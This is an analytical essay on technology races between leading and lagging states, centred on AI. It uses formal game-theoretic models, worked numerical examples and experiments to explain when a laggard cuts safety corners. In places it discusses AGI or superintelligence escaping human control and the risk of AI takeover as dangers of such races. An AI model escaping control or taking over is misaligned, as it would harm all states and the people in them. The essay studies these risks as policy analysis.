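# AI races between unequal states: why the weaker side takes risks, and what credible signals and a technological lead can do about it

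## What a race between unequal states is, and what has to be judged

A technology race between states is a contest to develop and use a powerful technology before a rival does. The states are seldom equally capable. The leader is the state with the greater capability in that technology, and the laggard is the state behind it. In computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), for instance, the United States leads with about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China lags with about 15 percent, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs.

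A laggard can give up, wait until it understands the technology better, or rush. If the technology is dangerous, the laggard's choice matters to other states too, because an accident may also harm them.

### The basic terms

A laggard is tempted to rush because tests and staged introduction slow a programme down, and because the version of a technology most likely to win the race is often not the one least likely to cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a formal model of races around this safety-performance trade-off in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Ukraine's AI-guided drones show the trade-off on a small scale. Ukraine insists that a human confirms every strike, but confirmation takes time, as Späth points out, and is impossible where jamming has cut the radio link. A drone that needed no confirmation could strike in more places, but nobody could call off a mistaken strike.

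Sometimes the shortcut is to skip tests. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The same effect later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers.

That crash harmed only the United States. A shared disaster is an accident or loss of control that harms both rivals, whoever caused it. For example, a faulty AI system for analysing intelligence might report an incoming attack when there was none, and set off a war that neither side wanted.

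How much danger a state will accept depends partly on how much worse it would be for that state if its rival won safely than if it won itself. Few governments would risk a catastrophe to stop an ally from fielding a better missile defence first, but they might to stop an enemy. Some modellers call this quantity enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls it the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

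Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose one side's air-defence software is 5 percent better than the other's. The race is not very decisive if that lead gives it a 55 percent chance of prevailing, and extremely decisive if it gives it a 95 percent chance. Decisiveness is separate from the stakes, so two allies could run a highly decisive race with hardly anything at stake. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

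### Best responses, equilibria and signals

A state's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects its rival to do. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If either friend has already gone to their favourite, the other does best to join them. So there are two equilibria, one at each shop, and the friends' preferences do not determine which one they will reach.

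People who favour racing to advanced AI usually have a different game in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this game as a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's; only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

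The state does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if racing can cause a disaster that harms both states. Suppose the expected damage takes 2 points from each state if one races and 3 points from each if both do. Racing against a rival that holds back now brings 2 points, while holding back brings 3, so restraint is the best response to restraint. Against a rival that races, racing brings −1 and holding back −2, so racing is still the best response to racing. Like the coffee-shop game, this game has one equilibrium where both race and another where both hold back. Which one the states reach depends on what each believes about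 the other. The subtracted points are illustrative, but Roussel and colleagues derive the same kind of shift in a formal model as the harm from losing control increases.

The table also treats the two states as equals. When one is ahead, their best responses can differ. A leader that is confident of winning may prefer to be careful, while a laggard that would almost certainly lose by being careful prefers to rush.

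A credible signal is an act or disclosure that a rival can trust because a state with other intentions or capabilities would not or could not produce it. A statement that any state could make, known as cheap talk, proves little. In 2020 the US Department of Defense published ethical principles for AI, but a rival could reasonably have discounted them because a 2019 RAND assessment had found the department's testing "nowhere close to ensuring" the safety of AI applications. Scharre, who reports both facts, thinks that spending on safety research and test facilities may persuade other states better than statements do.

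### Military AI and general AI

People use "AI race" for two different contests. In a race to field military AI, states compete to put autonomous weapons, cyber tools and decision-support software into service. Much of this already exists. Späth writes that in February 2026, American planners selected more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours using the Maven Smart System, targeting software that ran partly on Anthropic's AI model Claude. In April, Ukrainian forces seized an enemy position using only unmanned machines, which Späth describes as a first in military history.

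A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable. AI systems that improve AI might produce it quickly, in a self-reinforcing cycle that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Whoever controlled superintelligence could then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

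The dangers differ too. With military AI, the main fears are accidents and wars that escalate faster than leaders can follow. With general AI, the system itself might escape human control, and the state that built it would then have won nothing. Some officials might run that risk anyway, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that governments could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

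Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal ("there is no GDP race"), and the only one they can identify for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. By that standard, the competition in military AI is not a race, since a state that falls behind in drone guidance this year can copy or counter the advance next year. States can still cut corners in this competition, and Scharre expects the pressure to do so to be worst in wartime, when a military may not have time to catch up later.

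The contests also intensify each other. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to general AI to speed up the automation of warfare, including decisions about nuclear launches. They note that automated launch might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Findings about one contest do not automatically hold for the other, so it helps to know which work concerns which.

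| Work | Technology at stake | Danger considered |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | Security-relevant technologies, in areas such as AI | Inadvertent escalation, uncontrolled proliferation |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A powerful and dangerous new military technology | A disaster that affects all states |
| Scharre | Military AI | Accidents, less human control over fighting |
| Roussel and colleagues | Superintelligence | Loss of control |
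| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | AGI, or any AI that gives a decisive strategic advantage | AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and others |
| Rendall and colleagues | AGI and superintelligence | Being overtaken, war, loss of control |

These works are not all independent of each other, because Leonard Dung is an author of all three works on general AI and Robert Trager is an author of both formal models in the first two rows.

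A result about military technology applies to general AI only to the extent that its assumptions do. Both contests plausibly involve a trade-off between safety and performance, but assumptions about the prize are less likely to carry over. A laggard weighing defeat against disaster may well choose differently if defeat means permanent subjection rather than a weaker air force.

### Is "arms race" the right name?

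Scharre did not think AI competition between states was an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time. Their rivalry must drive the growth, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25.

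Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and policy, but said they did not meet the one about money. Bloomberg Government had estimated American military spending on AI research at $5 billion for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Scharre also objected that AI is not a weapon but something more like electricity, and that private companies make most of the investment in it, largely for purposes other than arms. He preferred to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own security reduce the security of others.

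The spending figure is out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees drones and other unmanned systems, up from $225.9 million. The total defence request was 42 percent larger than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). On its face, that is far above Wallace's threshold.

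The request is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that it covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so it isn't comparable to the 2020 figure for AI research. It was also only a request, and most of the money depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress (Breaking Defense, 2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation in October. Even if Congress approved the full amount, Wallace's definition would also require a matching surge on the other side.

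Späth sees AI as a "first-past-the-post" race only for the United States and China, for whom the loss from coming second compounds. Other states can use openly released models, which now catch up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and need only bargain over the terms of their dependence on foreign chips and data centres. Much of this catching up comes from distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and Späth accepts that this erodes the American edge. But if rivals can copy a lead within months, it is hard to see why coming second should be so damaging, unless the leader can use those months to gain a permanent advantage.

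A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), sorts arms races by what the states are competing over. A latent arms race is over the resources behind military power, such as chips, computing power and talent. A conventional one is over deployable forces, and an existential one is a contest that states present as necessary for national or regime survival. The thesis finds all three in the US-China rivalry, but mainly the latent kind. On this view, much of the private investment that Scharre had set aside as not being about arms is central to the race.

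The thesis also links latent races most closely to war, and suggests that existential races can give rivals a reason to cooperate. This seems to conflict with Roussel and colleagues, who find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Both could be right if fear of the technology makes rivals more willing to cooperate and fear of each other makes them less willing.

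Believing that a race is under way can help start one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to build it first. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

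Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe how the story of an AI race can sustain itself. Officials cite the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. American export rules led the chip designer Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the H800, for sale in China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competitive model on it in 2025. American officials treated this as a leak and a reason for tighter controls, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that the blockade had failed. Talk of a race can also weaken safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how policymakers and industry leaders, above all in the United States, invoke the race to resist regulation at home.

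Most of this evidence shows how officials argue, but not that they would have spent less without the story. Battlefield results also affect spending. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere shifted funds into autonomous systems and counter-drone defences.

A laggard's incentives are more useful for predicting what it will do than whether the competition is called a race. A state that gains by deploying first, and can do so by accepting more danger, may take that risk whether its rival spends 0.7 percent or 7 percent of its defence budget on AI.

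### What has to be judged

Anyone advising a government on such a race has to answer six questions. Their order is practical, since there is little point in working out how to reassure a weaker state that would not have taken risks anyway.

1. Will the laggard gamble? Its distance from the leader matters, and so do its fear of the leader's victory and its fear of a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.
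2. Do limits on the leader change that? A domestic constraint is a law, court, electorate, company policy or professional norm that limits what a government can build or use. A laggard might see one as a reason to relax, or as its chance to get ahead.
3. What should each side reveal? Information about where the race stands could show a laggard that it has no hope, or that it is close enough to try.
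4. Can the leader lower the stakes of losing? A laggard that expects to remain secure after its rival wins has less reason to gamble, but it needs grounds for that expectation.
5. Can the leader promise restraint? The laggard has to believe that the promise will hold after the leader has won, when breaking it would be easiest.
6. Is a lead enough? If a long lead discouraged every laggard, the leader could concentrate on staying ahead. But a laggard that expects to lose for good may consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop its rival before the advantage arrives.

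## When a lagging state will cut corners on safety

Suppose a lagging state could deploy a new weapon now, before properly understanding it. Whether it does so depends largely on what it expects to happen if it waits. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the considerations combine.

The laggard gets one attempt, which has a 10 percent chance of causing a shared disaster and a 30 percent chance of winning the race. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly, and the laggard faces the same odds as if it had made no attempt. Without an attempt, it loses with probability L, here 80 percent, and otherwise wins safely. Winning scores 0, a disaster scores −1, and losing scores −e, where e is the enmity between the rivals. A state with e = 0.5 considers its rival's victory half as bad as a disaster.

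For that state, waiting is worth −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.40. Trying is worth −0.34, which is the sum of −0.10 for the chance of disaster and −0.6 × 0.40 = −0.24 for the chance that the attempt fails and the state faces the same bad odds again. It therefore gambles. A state with e = 0.2 gets −0.16 from waiting and about −0.20 from trying, so it waits.

In general, the laggard gambles when

e × L × (chance that the attempt ends the race) > chance of disaster

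An attempt ends the race if it wins or causes a disaster, and the chance of one or the other is 40 percent here. The left side is the expected loss the laggard avoids by ending the race before its rival wins. The right side is what it risks to avoid that loss. With these numbers, the laggard gambles if e is above 0.31. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, e would have to be above 0.83.

The table gives the enmity needed in other cases, with the chance of disaster kept at 10 percent.

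| Chance that the attempt wins | L = 50% | L = 80% | L = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5% | never | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2% | never | never | 0.83 |

"Never" means that the laggard would have to think defeat worse than disaster.

A state that falls further behind moves to the right in this table, because it is more likely to lose if it waits, and down, because its shortcut is less likely to work. These movements have opposite effects, so distance from the leader doesn't by itself determine whether a state will cut corners.

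### How the full model works

The scoring comes from Stafford and colleagues, who model the same choice as a race of many rounds. Each of two states has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. At the start of each round, both states see both levels, then simultaneously choose what to deploy, if anything. At the end of the round, each state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state can therefore benefit from waiting, because it may learn to do the same thing more safely.

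A state at level 1 has only one version of the technology, which it can deploy or wait. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy its strongest version, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risking disaster or failure.

| Knowledge | What the state deploys | Chance of disaster | Chance of harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
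| Level 1 | Its only version | δ0 | σ1 |
| Level 2 | A weaker version | δ1 | σ1 |
| Level 2 | Its strongest version | δ0 | σ2 |
| Level 3 | Its strongest version | 0 | 0 |

The chance of winning is whatever remains. A stronger version is more dangerous than a weaker one (δ0 is larger than δ1), and a more capable version fails less often (σ2 is smaller than σ1). The authors call 1 − σ1 "low-tech performance", meaning the chance that the less capable technology ends the race, by victory or by disaster.

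"Version" covers procedures as well as hardware. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him, even though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by accident. This way of deploying the same warheads was more effective but less safe.

If both states deploy in the same round, the one with the more capable version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides the order. Unlike in an ordinary race, a leader that expects the laggard to act recklessly may therefore deploy its own strongest version to finish the race first.

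The payoffs are those in the simple example, with e between 0 and 1. The analysis covers only equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy and respond only to current knowledge levels. When there are several, the results are for the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so real rivals can do worse. The difference between the best and worst equilibria is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each state then holds back only if it expects the other to.

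### Why a capable laggard is more dangerous than an equal

Stafford and colleagues examine whether close races are safer by comparing a race in which one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. Under their Proposition 2, the answer depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance.

| e × low-tech performance | What the states do | More dangerous situation |
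|---|---|---|
| 2δ1 or less | Both wait until one masters the technology | Neither, since there is no risk |
| Between 2δ1 and a threshold τ | The laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy the weaker version | A tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys its only version; if it catches up, both deploy the weaker version | A gap |

The proposition holds if the weaker version is safe enough, the strongest version is neither very safe nor very dangerous, and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast. These conditions are not necessary, and the paper's calculations give a similar pattern for many other values.

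The boundary at 2δ1 is the rule from the simple example. If tied rivals both wait, they have even odds, so L is one half. Each is tempted to deploy the weaker version once e × ½ × low-tech performance exceeds δ1, or equivalently, once e × low-tech performance exceeds 2δ1.

A lagging state is more likely than not to lose the race, so it gains more than the leader by ending it early. But the only version of its AI that it can use to do so is its most dangerous one. In the paper's numerical example, the strongest version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 1 percent chance. If the lagging state catches up, it can get the same performance from a weaker version at a tenth of the danger or less, so the risk to both states can fall when they draw level.

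A frustrated laggard can accept very poor gambles. In this example, the model's restrictions on its parameters give the laggard's attempt less than a 4 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. Under the simple rule, a state that was otherwise certain to lose would still take a gamble with just under a 4 percent chance of winning once e was above about 0.73.

By contrast, a laggard whose low-tech performance is below a certain level waits, however much it fears its rival. Its technology would hardly ever work, so an attempt would add danger and do almost nothing to save it from defeat. The paper compares this to a footrace, in which runners who are far behind give up and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating. The runner most likely to cheat is one who could still win, but only by cutting across the grass.

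So a hopeless laggard can become more dangerous as it improves. Spying or open publication could give it technology good enough to gamble with before it understands how to use it safely. Further improvement might make it cautious again.

In this model, greater enmity never lowers the minimum risk of disaster, and often increases it. The authors would not expect Britain to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but they think Russia might. They suggest that Russia's emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons may be a high-risk strategy by a state that fears falling behind.

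Other countries could help a dangerous laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but the authors warn against treating either option as a general policy. Reducing enmity, or dissuading both sides from deploying the technology, may work better. A related model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can also trade technical knowledge for restraint under some conditions.

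### Do people who fall behind behave this way?

No data set records states choosing between safe and unsafe versions of a world-changing technology. There is better evidence about people in contests.

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can measure how much risk they take separately from how well they perform. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Athletes took more risk the further they were from first place, down to sixth. An athlete in sixth place announced a weight 1.8 kilograms higher than the same athlete would have in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. The effect shrank below sixth place, and beyond 17th place athletes took no more risk than leaders.

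Stafford and colleagues predict this pattern, in which frustrated competitors gamble and hopeless ones don't bother. The weightlifting study supports the part of the argument about rank. But a weightlifter who fails loses only the competition and harms nobody else, so the study can't show how the risk of a shared catastrophe would affect the decision to gamble.

In some models, even competitors with no hope of winning keep taking risks. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model a contest that players cannot leave, where they choose how variable their results are but cannot change the average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), players can drop out, and a risky move can change their average progress as well as its variability. The follower in that model stays in and hopes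 for a lucky leap only when it is not far behind.

A laggard with little hope of winning therefore needs a reason to stop, and in a race for dangerous technology that reason is the risk of disaster. A state that doesn't believe in the danger might keep making attempts with a 2 percent chance of success because it thinks it has nothing to lose. The laggard's behaviour depends on its own estimate of the risk, even if foreign experts have a better one.

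Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the effect of position more directly. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced it by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize but risked losing all its earnings, and this risk rose with its share of Unsafe choices. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

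Both hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often.

This is weaker support for the idea of a frustrated laggard than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round was a much stronger predictor than position. A real laggard may simply copy the leader, so anyone watching the laggard should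 also watch the leader.

### How safer technology can increase the danger

Stafford and colleagues find that when research makes a state's strongest technology safer, it can lead to risk compensation, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Each deployment becomes less likely to cause a disaster, but a state that had been holding back may now deploy.

They illustrate this with a race in which one state starts ahead and enmity is fairly low (e = 0.3). The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. It fails harmlessly half the time, while the strongest version of a state at level 2 does so only 5 percent of the time. Each state has a one-in-four chance of learning more in each round. They then vary the risk of "full" deployment, in which a state deploys its strongest version.

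If that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy their strongest versions. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium where the laggard waits and the leader deploys its weaker version, but both deploy their strongest versions if the laggard catches up. Above about 20 percent, both can wait while one is ahead and deploy only their weaker versions if they are tied. With these parameters, the model gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

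| Risk of full deployment | Behaviour in the safest equilibrium | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 17% |
| 18% | Laggard waits, leader uses its weaker version; both use their strongest if tied | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait; both use the weaker version if tied | 4% |

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of full deployment from 18 to 16 percent. The technology is slightly safer, but the race is now almost twice as likely to end in disaster. To get the overall risk back to 9 percent, they would have to reduce the risk of full deployment to about 9 percent.

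Bitter enemies behave differently because they are already willing to deploy their strongest versions. With e = 0.6 and everything else unchanged, both states do so until the risk reaches roughly 30 percent. Safety research that lowers the risk from 25 percent would then help immediately, since there is little restraint left to undermine. So safety work is most likely to backfire between rivals that are only moderately hostile and still holding back.

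For example, an army that keeps humans in charge of its drones because the software makes too many mistakes might remove the humans if the error rate fell modestly. The authors suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing small improvements until they add up to a large one, or work on making a less powerful system safer so that states choose it instead. They are not arguing against safety research in general.

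*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) both supports and limits this result. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. If getting ahead is not very dangerous, both firms race in the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies. If it is moderately dangerous, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if it is very dangerous, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

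Making unsafe technology less dangerous can therefore encourage racing in this model too. But faster progress in safety knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain, perhaps because firms that pace themselves can then advance more quickly. Racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can. The authors write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

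### Changing the rules of the race

In one variation on their model, Stafford and colleagues assume that a disaster harms only the state that causes it. During the Second World War, for example, the American military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets, and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Under this assumption, a rival's recklessness no longer gives a state a reason to hurry, because the rival's accident would not hurt anyone else. Both main results still hold. Wanting to beat its rival is enough to make a state take risks, even if it bears all of them itself.

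Another version of the model drops the assumption that the technology eventually becomes safe. Even a state at the highest level of knowledge runs the full risk if it deploys its strongest version of the technology. Waiting is therefore less attractive, but the pattern is similar. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and it is the safest situation when either is low.

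With three racers, safety depends on how many are behind. A race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. For values in between, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

The authors also suspect that restraint in a close race is harder when there are more racers. Under the simple rule, each of three equal rivals has more to gain by ending the race early than each of two would, because it expects to lose two times out of three instead of half the time.

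### Where the assumptions matter

In the model, a laggard that reaches level 2 can match the leader's performance and also knows as much about safety. Real states could close one of these gaps before the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and whose research speeds up as its own AI improves. The scenario assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at only half the leader's full-speed rate. Such a follower could catch up in capability and still be more dangerous than the leader. The reassuring result about ties applies only to a laggard that has learned safety along the way, and it might not learn this by copying a finished product.

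Stafford and colleagues also keep the speed of research fixed. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose their speed. In their model's equilibrium with restraint, the follower always races, while the leader eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The follower still adds no danger while it is behind, because only the most advanced capability creates risk and both firms rely on the same safety knowledge.

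In one model the danger comes from the frontier, and in the other it comes from a state using something it doesn't understand. The second view seems closer to the truth for military AI, because a second-rate early-warning system can start a war by mistake even if another country has a better one. The answer is less clear for general AI. If only the most capable systems could escape human control, a lagging state would matter mainly through the pressure it put on the leader, until it came close to the frontier itself.

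#### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

In the simple rule, a laggard is more cautious when a disaster is more likely or would be more damaging. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this deterrent disappears once a winner-takes-all race to AGI is under way. If a disaster would hurt both rivals equally no matter who caused it, the damage cancels out when each rival compares its options.

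Suppose the leader is about to deploy a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The laggard can wait, or it can deploy first with the same chance of catastrophe. Waiting would not lower the risk, and deploying first lets the laggard win in the other 90 percent of cases, so it deploys however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan concludes that even a serious accident short of extinction would not stop the race, because the prize would still be there to win.

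The cost of a catastrophe cancels out only if the two risks are the same. If the leader's system had only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the laggard would raise the risk by 9 percentage points by going first, and the cost would again affect its decision. Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge makes deployment safer, so their laggard usually adds to the risk by going first. Tan's laggard expects a disaster to be just as likely if it holds back.

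Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude nearly the opposite, that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of building it first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. In their model, the rivals choose before the race starts, when each can still hope that the other will hold back, while in Tan's account each assumes that the other is accelerating. On either account, a laggard has less reason to be careful if the leader doesn't appear to be.

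#### What if research is expensive?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that research costs nothing. The authors considered adding a cost, since a state that found the race ruinously expensive might gamble just to end it. They expect this to be rare because states usually can't turn large amounts of national wealth into faster research, and if they could, they would often prefer to invest in another source of power. This reasoning is less convincing for advanced AI, where money buys computing power, which speeds up research.

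Scarcity can also make a competitor less safe because resources spent on speed can't be spent on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between the two. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI, if achieved, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

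In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is larger or smaller than that size. If the result carries over to states, depriving a lagging state of chips would slow it down but might not make it safer, because it could recover some of the lost speed by spending less on tests.

A laggard may also quit the race, which the original model doesn't allow. If quitting is possible, the authors expect corner-cutting to be worst just before the laggard gives up, when a little extra progress is worth the most.

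#### What if defeat is worse than disaster?

The model requires e to be below 1, so that each state would rather see its rival win than suffer the disaster. The authors have in mind leaders who would prefer a foreign hegemon to a nuclear war that destroyed both countries. Some leaders might not agree, particularly if defeat meant their own death or the end of their regime while a disaster seemed survivable.

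If e × L is above 1, the simple rule has the strange result that a laggard with no chance of winning will risk disaster to stop the leader from winning, instead of giving up. Suppose e = 1.5 and L = 80 percent, so that waiting is worth −1.2. An attempt with a 10 percent chance of disaster and no chance of winning is then worth making, because disaster, at −1, is better than what the laggard expects from waiting. The leader therefore can't make itself safe by pulling further ahead.

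That is an extreme case. Rendall and colleagues think a government could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, and it could do so without believing defeat to be worse than disaster. For example, a state that would otherwise be certain to lose would make an attempt with a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of victory if e were above 0.29. It could therefore gamble even if it regarded disaster as three times as bad as losing. Rendall and colleagues think much depends on whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If officials believe it could, even otherwise responsible ones may cut corners.

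### What to look for in a real laggard

Outsiders cannot observe e or L directly, and a lagging state has reasons to misrepresent both. Its conduct is more informative. A state that delays a weapon after a failed test shows that it takes the danger seriously, while one that cancels the tests is either desperate or unaware of the risk. No single sign is enough, because a state that fears defeat may still do nothing if its technology is useless, and a capable state may do nothing if it could tolerate defeat.

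| What to observe | Makes a gamble more likely | Makes a gamble less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of its best current version | It works against a capable opponent in tests or in combat | Simple countermeasures defeat it |
| Its prospects if it waits | The gap is growing, or the leader is close to mastering the technology | The gap is closing, or the leader has paused |
| What it expects defeat to mean | Loss of territory, nuclear deterrent or regime | Loss of sales or prestige |
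| Its own view of the danger | It skips tests and punishes people who report accidents | It delays deployment when tests go badly |
| Safer alternatives | Only its least understood version can compete | A weaker version would do most of the job |
| Its safety knowledge | It copied the capability without the experience behind it | It has its own testers, accident records and safety researchers |
| The leader's conduct | The leader deploys systems that look just as dangerous | The leader is visibly more careful than it has to be |
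| Recent safety research | A small improvement has just made deployment seem tolerable | The strongest version still looks too dangerous to use |

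## When the leader is held back at home

Suppose the leading state's parliament bans weapons that choose their own targets, and a weaker rival has no such ban. The ban makes the rival less likely to lose if it waits, so it has less reason to gamble. But the ban also slows the leader, which makes a gamble more likely to succeed.

The kind of domestic limit matters too. A ban on building a weapon slows the leader down. Voters' dislike of casualties may not, but it makes the leader less likely to go to war with the weapon after building it, so the laggard has less to fear from losing the race.

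### A model of restraint on one side

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities determine what they do:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is 0 if the states are level and has no upper limit.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be far above 1, since human extinction would be worse than any victory is good.
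- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

Each state also has a safety level, s. A state that pauses has s = 1 and cannot cause a catastrophe. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that bad.

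A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. With W = 1, this corresponds to an enmity of e = 1/(1 + C) on the scale used for the simple rule above, so C = 1 gives e = 0.5 and C = 5 gives e of about 0.17.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp is the exponential function. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. The expected payoff to either state is

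chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's.

Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds from this. Each is the value of C above which a state prefers to pause, given what its rival does. The last column gives the values for an example with a clear leader (Δ = 0.2), little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and a prize that goes entirely to the winner (W = 1).

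| State | Its rival | The state pauses if C is above | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | −0.38 |
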